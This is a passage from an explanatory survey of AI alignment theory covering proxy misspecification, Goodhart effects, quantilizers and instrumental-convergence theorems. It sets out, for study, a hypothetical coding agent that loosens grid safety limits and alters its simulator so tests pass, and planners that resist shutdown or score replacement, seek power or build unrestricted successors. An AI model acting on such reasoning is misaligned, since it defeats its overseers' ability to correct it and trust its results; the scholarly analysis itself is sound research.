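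In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to measuring catastrophe against the worst case, which is what a malicious and well-informed agent would bring about. The usual worry is about harm as a by-product, as when people who cut down a rainforest harm the animals in it without meaning to. They propose two other reference points. One is the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The other is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, and an agent's performance is more catastrophic the closer the value of its outcome is to this one. Their example is a city built in the computer game Minecraft. Replacing every block at random would destroy the city, but the result would almost certainly not contain the buildings that its designer hates most.

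By this standard, an error can be serious even if it doesn't affect the worst state. Suppose training wrongly gave the value 1 to one of the four railway settings, chosen at random. A strong optimiser would choose that setting, and true utility would be 0.5 on average, the same as if someone had set the switches by tossing coins. The three correct values would make no difference. The important question is therefore whether training creates any false peaks, wherever they fall.

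Ordinary training creates an incomplete measure of value in at least one constructed case. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves among three states: home, a queue and a show. Each step at home is worth 0, each step in the queue is worth −1, and the show, which lasts one step, is worth 20. When the agent tries to leave home, it has a 1 in 15 chance per step of reaching the queue. From the queue it can go straight into the show, and after the show it returns home. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle, which earns about 1.1 per step on average.

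People who compare single steps will choose the queue over staying at home, because it leads to the show. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people choose whatever is most rewarding at the time. Marklund and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, this method gives each state a score that reflects its long-run value. The queue then scores nearly as high as the show, and because an agent can stay in the queue indefinitely, maximising the learned score keeps it there for ever at −1 per step, the worst average possible. Nobody placed the peak in this score by hand, but Marklund and colleagues designed the environment to be sensitive to this mistake, and their proof assumes that people judge long-run value perfectly. If people compare longer sequences, the learned score mixes immediate reward with long-run value. Even a small share of long-run value has the same effect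 when the show is valuable enough and the wait at home is long enough.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often optimising a proxy too far reduces the true reward. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with random true rewards and proxies ranging from close copies to unrelated functions. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This figure does not estimate how often trained systems fail, because it includes drops of any size and the rewards were random instead of learned from people. It does show that the pattern can occur without a specially designed spike. Marklund and colleagues, in their work on consequentialist objectives, instead calculate how much information a proxy must contain before a capable maximiser can safely use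 it.

### Revising the proxy as one goes

So far the designers have chosen a proxy once and left it alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens when designers do more than this. The simplest safeguard is to make the planner hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, and the recommender stops in the second row of its table, at 19.5. This safeguard is hard to apply when nobody has listed the missing attributes.

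Alternatively, people can inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the planner a new proxy or switch it off. Between two inspections, a wasteful planner could still destroy a great deal of diversity for a little revenue, so people can rule out a loss only by switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient planner, which gives up a missing attribute only in exchange for something in the proxy. They also assume that the planner changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, whereas Wiener worried in 1959 that machines would act too fast for people to intervene.

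People then have to choose the right attributes for each proxy. They choose by sensitivity, the true utility gained by spending a little more of the budget on an attribute. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so sensitivity starts at 0.25 for A and B and 0.083 for C and D. The designers' choice of A + B was therefore right at the start, and it stayed right until all four attributes reached 5. The harm came from keeping it after that.

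If people can both revise the proxy and have the planner hold everything else constant, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best possible state. Each proxy must include the most and the least sensitive attributes. In the recommender example, four proxies are enough if the planner finishes with each before receiving the next:

| Proxy | Resulting A, B, C, D | True utility |
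| --- | --- | --- |
| (Start) | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 16 |
| A + C | 5.48, 2, 5.48, 6 | 18.95 |
| B + D | 5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47 | 19.90 |
| A + B | 5, 5, 5.48, 4.47 | 19.95 |
| C + D | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this method requires. The proxy may need to include any of the attributes at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also measure true utility to find the sensitivities, and monitor the other attributes to hold them constant. The proof also relies on compactness, which excludes any true utility function with a lower bound.

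How damaging this is depends on why the proxy was incomplete. If the designers could have measured everything but found it too laborious to write it all down at once, revision works, and they need only the ranking of the sensitivities, not their exact values. If they left out community well-being because nobody knows how to measure it, the method fails at the second step in the table, when D must be added to the proxy.

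Neth suggests a weaker rule, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop as soon as true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. To follow it, people need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. The rule does not guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, since things may get worse from the first step. In the recommender example, it would stop the planner at 20 if people noticed the decline immediately. If they noticed only when diversity and well-being had fallen to 1, they would be back at 16 with nothing gained.

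Neth points out that the effects on true utility might be delayed, and that people may misjudge what caused a change in it. A natural disaster can lower true utility while the planner is doing good, or true utility can rise for unrelated reasons while the planner does harm. The rule also assumes that the planner lets people switch it off, which is a separate problem.

Karwowski and colleagues offer a stopping rule that does not require observing true utility. They treat the proxy and the true reward as two directions and assume that people know the largest possible angle between them. As the planner reaches its limits, each further change raises the proxy by less. The planner stops once the gain per unit of change falls below a threshold set by the angle, because the true reward might then be falling. In the recommender example the angle is 45 degrees, so the rule would stop the planner at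 (5, 5, 5, 5). If the designers allowed for 60 degrees to be safe, it would stop at 19.5.

In experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. People using the rule don't have to notice a decline, but they do have to know in advance how wrong the proxy is. If the true angle is larger than they think, the rule may protect them no better than having no rule.

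Stopping a system when things get worse also works only if the decline is gradual enough for people to act. The recommender reduces diversity and well-being little by little, so people have time to intervene. But when a planner picks the highest-scoring railway setting, the first sign of its error is the crash. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit the search itself, such as quantilizers, over relying on tests before deployment.

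## Theorems on how much must be specified and how hard to search

A planner can go wrong even when its score has no obvious fault, such as omitting an attribute or rating a terrible state as the best one. Even if the score is right on average, the more plans the planner compares, the more it tends to pick one that the score overrates. Whether this does harm depends on how the errors are distributed and how much information about people's wishes the score contains.

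### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average, because an error in an option's favour makes it more likely to be chosen.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets nothing. Adding options increases the disappointment:

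| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction.

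The optimizer's curse disappoints people, but it does not by itself make them worse off. Suppose the true utilities of a planner's options are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the errors. A plan's true utility is then, on average, half its score. The best of 100 plans scores about 3.5 and has a true utility of 1.8, while the best of a million scores 6.9 and has a true utility of 3.4. Searching harder widens the gap between score and true utility, as expected from the argument's third premise, but it also finds a better plan.

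Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the value expected before making it, and moving less reliable estimates further. In the last example, this means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A plan that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1 drops to 1.5, but one that scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 2 drops to 0.8. This correction requires knowing how much plans vary in true utility and how unreliable each score is. People who use a proxy because they cannot measure true utility may not be able to supply either number.

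### When very large errors are common

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so extreme values are much rarer than in a heavy-tailed one.

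*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of true utility and an independent error. In one of its models, the planner picks at random among the plans that score above some bar, and a higher bar means more optimisation pressure. If true utility has no upper limit and the error's tail is light enough, the expected true utility of the chosen plan grows without limit as the bar rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected true utility approaches the average for all plans as the bar rises, which is what the planner would get by picking any plan at random.

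Let true utility again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares normal errors, also with standard deviation 1, with heavy-tailed errors that are always at least 1 and exceed any x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

| Score of the chosen plan | Expected true utility, normal errors | Expected true utility, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

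With normal errors, a plan that scores 10 is most likely worth 5, with an error of 5. With heavy-tailed errors, one plan in a thousand has an error above 10, while a plan truly worth 10 almost never occurs, so nearly all of the score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the search only loses its whole benefit and doesn't make the outcome worse than it would be without the search.

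Even light-tailed errors can lead a search to mediocre plans if the errors depend on true utility. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for plans worth between −1 and 1, and is exactly right for all others. The score is unbiased for every plan. But mediocre plans that score 6 because of a large positive error are far more common than plans truly worth 6, so nearly all the plans that score above a high threshold are worth 1 or less.

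To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined reward models for language models. They used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to rate 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the ratings roughly followed a normal distribution. They then searched for texts with unusually high ratings. The highest-rated text they found scored 2.2, compared with a typical 0.3, and Llama would practically never have written it. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though a stronger search might have found worse cases among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Other researchers have nonetheless found that training hard against small reward models lowers true utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors and true utility are not independent.

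### How many bits a safe score needs

Kwa and colleagues take the errors as given. Marklund and colleagues, in their work on consequentialist objectives, calculate how much designers would have to specify about their preferences to make a planner's score safe. They assume that the designers must fix the score before they know which outcomes the planner will be able to reach, that true utility lies between −1 and 1, and that the planner has a perfect model of its environment.

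Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe against two baselines, which are exact versions of the reference points in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true utility that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true utility when a capable agent maximises a score that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot with a random score would rearrange the world to increase that score, and the result might look nothing like the world people know.

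Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value to be well above it. They place a safety threshold, V†, between V₀ and V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true utility that results from maximising the uninformed score. Performance is catastrophic if expected true utility is below V†. Because expected utility is an average, a planner with a 40% chance of a perfect outcome and a 60% chance of a worthless one would count as catastrophic at a threshold of 0.5.

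Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. An incompetent agent would struggle to get even one code change accepted. Forbidding this trick would leave too many others to list, as with wishes to the Outcome Pump.

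The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments that the designers think possible. Write p for the attainability of the most attainable outcome, b for V̄ + σ̄/2, and I(r*; r̂) for the number of bits of information that the score r̂ contains about true utility r*. According to Theorem 1, a planner can reach the safety threshold only if

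I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p, where D = V† · log₂(V† / b) + (1 − V†) · log₂((1 − V†) / (1 − b)).

Designers who convey their preferences in a message of fixed length must send at least I(r*; r̂) bits. A person's choice between two results conveys at most one bit. If the score contains less information than D / p, the planner performs catastrophically.

Take a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term, b, of 0.01. Then D is 0.5 · log₂(50) + 0.5 · log₂(0.505), or about 2.3 bits. The total depends on p:

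| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 2.3 bits | Less than a byte |
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

Designers could easily supply 290 kilobytes, about the size of a short book's text. People would have to make at least 2.3 trillion choices between pairs to supply 290 gigabytes.

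Marklund and colleagues explain the division by p with a special case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe, only 1% are safe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The planner will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The designers don't know which group that is, so they have to make the score put a safe outcome at the top of many groups. Identifying one safe outcome among a hundred takes about 6.6 bits. A threshold of 0.5 requires a safe winner in only half of the groups, and the designers needn't choose which half, so the average falls to 2.3 bits per group. Multiplying by a million groups gives the total in the table.

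### Where the large numbers come from

The rarity of safe outcomes affects the total much less than attainability does. Lowering b from 0.01 to one in a million raises D from 2.3 bits to 9.0, while lowering attainability by the same factor of 10,000 multiplies the total by 10,000. The argument that the total is impractically large therefore depends mostly on attainability.

For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that any particular record is so hard to attain that the score would have to cover millions or billions of them. That estimate of terabytes seems too high, because by their own analysis D grows with the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome rather than the number needed to describe it in full. If one record in a million is safe, finding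 one takes about 20 bits, however long the records are.

Low attainability is more plausible when outcomes are complete records, because nobody can control every line of a log. But Theorem 1 also assumes that the true utility of each outcome is independent of every other's, which is implausible when outcomes are distinguished this finely. It would mean that learning that people like one future reveals nothing about a future that differs from it by a single log entry.

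Theorem 2 relaxes independence by grouping similar outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true utility, different cells are independent, and the planner knows the cell boundaries. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps. In their special case, the environment is deterministic and each cell's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

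Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are attainable only together, the cell's attainability is also one in a million, and the score needs at least 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, an agent can reach at least one 63% of the time, and the minimum falls to 3.7 bits. Ordinary goals often resemble the second case. For example, many grid operators could run the grid for a year without a blackout, though none could make the year match a log specified in advance.

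With a minimum of only 3.7 bits, the theorem no longer shows that a safe score is hard to specify, but this is a lower bound, and designers could need far more. Marklund and colleagues could reply that a year without blackouts covers more than one cell, since people also care how the operator prevented them and what it cost. If human values depend on as many things as Yudkowsky believes, the cells may be tiny and hard to hit. The dispute is therefore about how finely people's values divide the possible futures and how precisely a capable planner could steer between them, and the theorems do not settle either question.

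Both theorems also assume that true utility is unrelated to what is attainable. This is doubtful for people, who formed their preferences in the world they live in and have spent a long time making the outcomes they like easier to reach.

Another assumption that raises the number of bits needed is that the designers fix the score in advance. In the special case with a million groups, they needed 2.3 million bits because they did not know which group would be attainable. If they could wait until the planner had found out, they would need only 2.3 bits to identify a safe outcome in that group. Marklund and colleagues accept that a planner should do better if it keeps learning what people want. The designers could comment on what they see it do, and the planner could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or infer people's preferences from its surroundings. They leave it to later work to establish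 when this would avert catastrophe.

Marklund and colleagues write that their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce. But a system trained on such an objective may not maximise it. They point out that developers often stop training early and then deploy the system with frozen parameters, after which it does not explicitly optimise anything. Some researchers worry that such systems behave as if they were still pursuing an objective, but the theorems do not show that this happens.

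### Searching less hard

If designers cannot supply enough information, they can instead make the planner search less hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law for a planner that maximises

λ · (expected score) − (divergence from the starting policies).

The starting policies are the best ones available without any information, and they achieve V₀ on average. The optimisation pressure is λ, and at λ = 0 the planner stays with the starting policies. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution P is from the starting distribution Q. It is the sum over all options x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

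Theorem 3 guarantees that, however few bits the designers can convey, some score within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, gives an expected true utility higher than V₀. This requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true utility. The proof uses a score made of a scaled-down copy of true utility, η · r*, plus a lot of independent noise. Raising λ slightly from zero shifts probability towards policies with higher scores. The noise cancels out on average, so the scaled-down copy produces a small gain.

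The gain may be very small. In the proof, true utility initially rises with λ at a rate of η times the variance in true utility among the starting policies. If η is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, each unit of λ at first adds about 0.004 to true utility. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the best λ, and searching past it could lead to the catastrophe in Theorem 1.

Developers of language models already limit optimisation pressure in similar ways. They stop training early, or they penalise KL divergence from a base model, usually the model before it was trained on the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay close to the base model while making a few very rare outputs far more likely.

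Suppose errors again exceed x with probability 1/x³, so that the base model produces an output with an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A new policy could produce such outputs once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behave exactly like the base model. This would raise the average score by at least 10 but add only about 0.0003 to the KL divergence, compared with about 3.6 for always choosing the best of 100 outputs from the base model. True utility would barely change, because the policy so rarely departs from the base model.

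Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also prove that the opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent. As the same penalty weakens, true utility rises without limit, provided that it has no upper limit. Designers could also prevent the failure by capping the score, but a stock-trading system with a capped score would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

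### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of MIRI in 2015, is a planner that limits how far any single action's probability can rise above its starting level. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes those starting levels as a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each one. The planner ranks the actions by expected score. Instead of taking the best, it picks at random from the top fraction q, such as 10% or 1%, weighting each action by its base probability.

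The top 1% contains a hundredth of the base's total probability, so choosing from it makes no action more than 100 times as likely as before. Expected harm is therefore at most 100 times what it would be if the planner drew an action from the base. If the planner chooses from the top fraction q, the limit is 1/q times. This holds however wrong the score is, as long as harm is never negative.

Suppose one in a million actions from the base would cause a disaster. For several values of q, the table gives the highest possible chance of disaster and, if scores in the base follow a normal distribution, the average score of the chosen action.

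| Planner picks from | Highest chance of disaster | Average score, in standard deviations above the base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole base | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 |
| Top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 |
| Top 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 4.0 |
| Top millionth | Certain | 4.9 |

The chance of disaster reaches these limits if the score ranks every disastrous action above all others, as could happen with an unlucky choice of proxy. Even then, a planner that picks from the top 1% gets more than half the score of one that picks from the top millionth, with a ten-thousandth of the risk. Taylor also proved that any method with a higher expected score must make some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base.

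Quantilizers lose usefulness because the limit applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If one in a trillion plans from the base would cure cancer, a planner that picks from the top 1% has at most a one in ten billion chance of choosing one. To find such a plan reliably, it would have to pick from roughly the top trillionth, and the guarantee against disaster would then be worthless. Designers can therefore expect a quantilizer to do familiar tasks somewhat better than people do, but not to find the unprecedented solutions that make consequentialist objectives attractive. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point about every method that limits capability, and they regard reducing the risk without this loss as an open problem.

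The guarantee also depends on how rare disasters are in the base. If 1% of traffic engineers' plans improve the average journey time only by driving people off the roads, and those plans score highest, a planner that picks from the top 1% will pick only those plans. In Cross and colleagues' railway example, a base that gives the four switch settings equal chances already causes a crash a quarter of the time. Picking from the top half by the faulty score raises this to half the time. A base drawn from what signallers normally do would be much safer, but designers would need such a base for every task. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. It also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until the system suddenly fails.

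MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. Each choice can make an outcome up to 100 times more likely, and these factors multiply over several choices. Suppose a disaster takes three particular steps, each with a 1% chance in the base distribution. Sampling from that distribution would cause the disaster once in a million attempts, but a planner that picks from the top 1% at every step could cause it with certainty. Applying the method once to the whole plan would cap the chance at 1 in 10,000, but only if the planner can settle the whole plan in advance.

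According to the essay *When to use quantilization*, the method is best when the score may hide losses of any size but no benefits, and when some fairly common actions score much better than average. If hidden losses cannot exceed a known and tolerable amount, maximising the score may be better. If actions can also have very large hidden benefits, only exact imitation of the base is safe, because a quantilizer might stop taking the actions that produce them. For example, someone might not know that some of their habits prevent accidents. A planner that picks from the top 1% of actions could drop all of those habits if they lower the score slightly.

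A planner with limits on its own search might also build another system without those limits. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to use quantilization in the systems it creates. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very rare in the base distribution. It would be rare in a base drawn from the habits of traffic engineers, but not in one drawn from those of software developers, who routinely write programs that maximise a score.

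## Arguments and theorems on instrumental convergence

When a planner's score is wrong, people can limit the damage by switching the planner off or replacing its score with a better one. If the argument's fourth premise is right, many planners, whatever their final goals, would have a reason to stop them. The case for the premise began as informal reasoning about what almost any goal requires. Researchers later proved theorems on the subject, and philosophers have asked how much follows from them.

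### Why different goals might call for the same means

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expects almost all self-improving systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their utility functions from being changed. The usual example is a chess robot whose only aim is to win games. As Omohundro explains in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot wins no more games in a future where someone has unplugged it, so it ranks that future low and has a reason to prevent it, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew could easily explain this logic to his friends, according to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

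Bostrom generalized the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals.

The traffic planner can illustrate the four most common candidates. Suppose it controls the ramps, has closed them and brought the average journey down to 20.7 minutes. Suppose also that some of its possible plans affect the council and the planner's own operation.

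The first instrumental goal is survival. If the council switches the planner off and reopens the ramps, the average returns to 28 minutes, so the planner gives higher scores to futures in which it keeps running.

The planner has a similar reason to keep its current goals. If the council replaces the score with one that also counts abandoned trips, the planner will choose the bus lanes, and the average will be 24.4 minutes. The planner evaluates this change with its current score, so it rates the change 3.7 minutes worse than no change. It may predict correctly that it would rate the bus lanes highly afterwards, but that prediction doesn't affect its current ranking.

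More resources, such as a larger budget or control of the neighbouring town's roads, would give the planner more plans to choose from. It can ignore plans that don't help, so its best available score cannot fall unless acquiring the resources uses up something that contributes to the score. More accurate predictions and a faster search also lead to higher-scoring plans. A theorem by the mathematician I. J. Good shows that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it.

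These goals can conflict. If the council makes the planner choose between adopting the new score and being switched off, accepting the new score is better by the old one, since 24.4 minutes is better than 28. Omohundro also allows for exceptional systems that would choose to modify their own utility functions.

The reasoning doesn't apply to a planner that searches only road layouts, because that planner has no plan for dealing with the council, just as Arbital's chess program has no plan for anything off the board. The reasoning also includes the benefits of each goal but not the downsides. Resisting the council might fail and leave the planner with a worse average than cooperating would have.

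### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this reasoning using Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves step by step among states and receives a reward in each.

In a simplified version of their example, an agent chooses between two branches. One leads to shutdown, a state that the agent can never leave. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can go to any of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there for ever. The agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so rewards along the way make no difference, and it goes to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. If the four rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. Shutdown is then best for one reward function in four, and the hub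 is best for the other three, although none of these functions rewards survival as such.

Turner and colleagues avoid the need for random draws by taking any reward function and counting its permutations, the functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. If the rewards of the four end states are 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of those.

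The proof takes any reward function for which shutdown is best and swaps the rewards of shutdown and A, which produces a function for which A is best. Each function for which shutdown is best is therefore paired with one for which it is not, so such functions cannot be a majority. This guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the permutations. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the guarantee to three quarters for the original example, which also has four states where the agent can stay. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, which can continue in thousands of ways, dying immediately may be best for only one reward function in a million.

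Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an agent could obtain from that state onwards by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5 and the hub has a power of 0.75, the expected highest of three rewards. In this sense, an agent seeks power if it moves to a state from which it could serve more goals, whether or not anyone else loses as a result.

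The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world that it can observe completely. The world must also be symmetrical, in that the part beyond one branch contains a copy of the part beyond the other. And the agent must be patient. If it cares only about its next reward, shutdown is as good as the hub for half of all reward functions. With a discount factor of γ, which means that each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for a share of

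1/2 − γ/4,

which is 37.5% at γ = 0.5 and 27.5% at γ = 0.9.

In the example, the agent can also avoid shutdown without risk. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability p and that failure leads to the worst possible reward, 0. If the agent is patient and rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attempt is worthwhile under a fraction 0.75p of reward functions. This is 75% when success is certain, 37.5% when p is 0.5, and 7.5% when p is 0.1. When p is below 2/3, accepting shutdown is better under most reward functions.

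The most questionable step is the count, which weights every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They reply that functions without bad incentives may still be hard to specify, which may be true but does not follow from the count.

Turner later became much more critical of these results. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about them, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects in the note that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. Developers use reward to adjust a neural network during training, and the resulting network need not aim at reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* reserves the term "reward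 optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose the reward if it could either get the reward or eat a pizza, but not both. An agent that learned from reward might prefer the pizza. Counting reward functions is then a poor way to count the goals that trained agents could have.

Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality. Their result requires only that an agent be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its parameters, such as its rewards, can redirect it to other outcomes. For example, an agent that picks the best of the four end states 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time still picks shutdown one time in four, averaged over all permutations of the rewards. An agent that had learned to shut down on request, whatever the rewards of the other states, would not be retargetable in this way, so whether the result applies depends on what training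 produces.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner still worries about people turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects, but sees no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without such instructions.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
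- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's statement moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a single sentence. Thorstad replies that money would help with many personal goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because people also value fairness, the law and each other's welfare. Ordinary Goal Pursuit also does not lead to the catastrophic kind, since nearly everyone wants some money but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

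By this test, Turner and colleagues' theorem supports less than it may appear to. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that is already trying to disempower them, but not why an agent would try to do so. An agent that increased its power from 0.5 to 0.75 might be doing so to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they do not prove it.

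Thorstad also applies the theorem's reasoning to a case where it favors harmless behavior. Designers could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it. If Dreamland had nine states, the small example would have twelve end states in all, and the best one would be in Dreamland for three in four reward functions. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go to Dreamland.

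Defenders could accept this conclusion, but then the danger has an easy remedy. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would value all ways of counting sheep about equally, so Dreamland is no more attractive than shutdown. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable but points out that it abandons the counting argument. Likewise, if the agent values A, B and C equally, they amount to one option, and shutdown is best for half of all reward functions instead of a quarter. The theorem's numbers therefore depend on how finely an agent's goals distinguish between outcomes, as does the number of bits a safe score needs.

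Thorstad's last objection is that permuting an agent's values does not show which values the agent is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady cross the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives the values of a robber, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but does not make Thorstad more likely to be a criminal. An AI system's training likewise makes some goals far more probable than others. This is a strong objection to reading the theorem's fractions as probabilities, but it does not establish that training makes dangerous goals rare. For that claim, Thorstad relies on the ability of advanced systems to learn morality.

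### What randomly chosen goals favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. Thorstad notes that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open.

A small calculation shows how such a bias can arise and how weak it may be. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, toss a coin between B and C, or toss a coin between D and E. If its rewards for the five outcomes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the certain option is best 38% of the time, compared with 33% without any bias. The average of two rewards is less likely to be extreme than a single reward, so the certain option is more likely than either coin toss to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst.

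It is unclear whether these biases make people less safe. People are unpredictable, so an agent biased toward leaving less to chance might try to control them, but a conflict with them would leave a great deal to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people could even reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney considers an agent that faces a finite series of choices and chance events and maximises the expected value of a random utility function. The function comes from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out only complete indifference. The agent's power at any point is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about from there.

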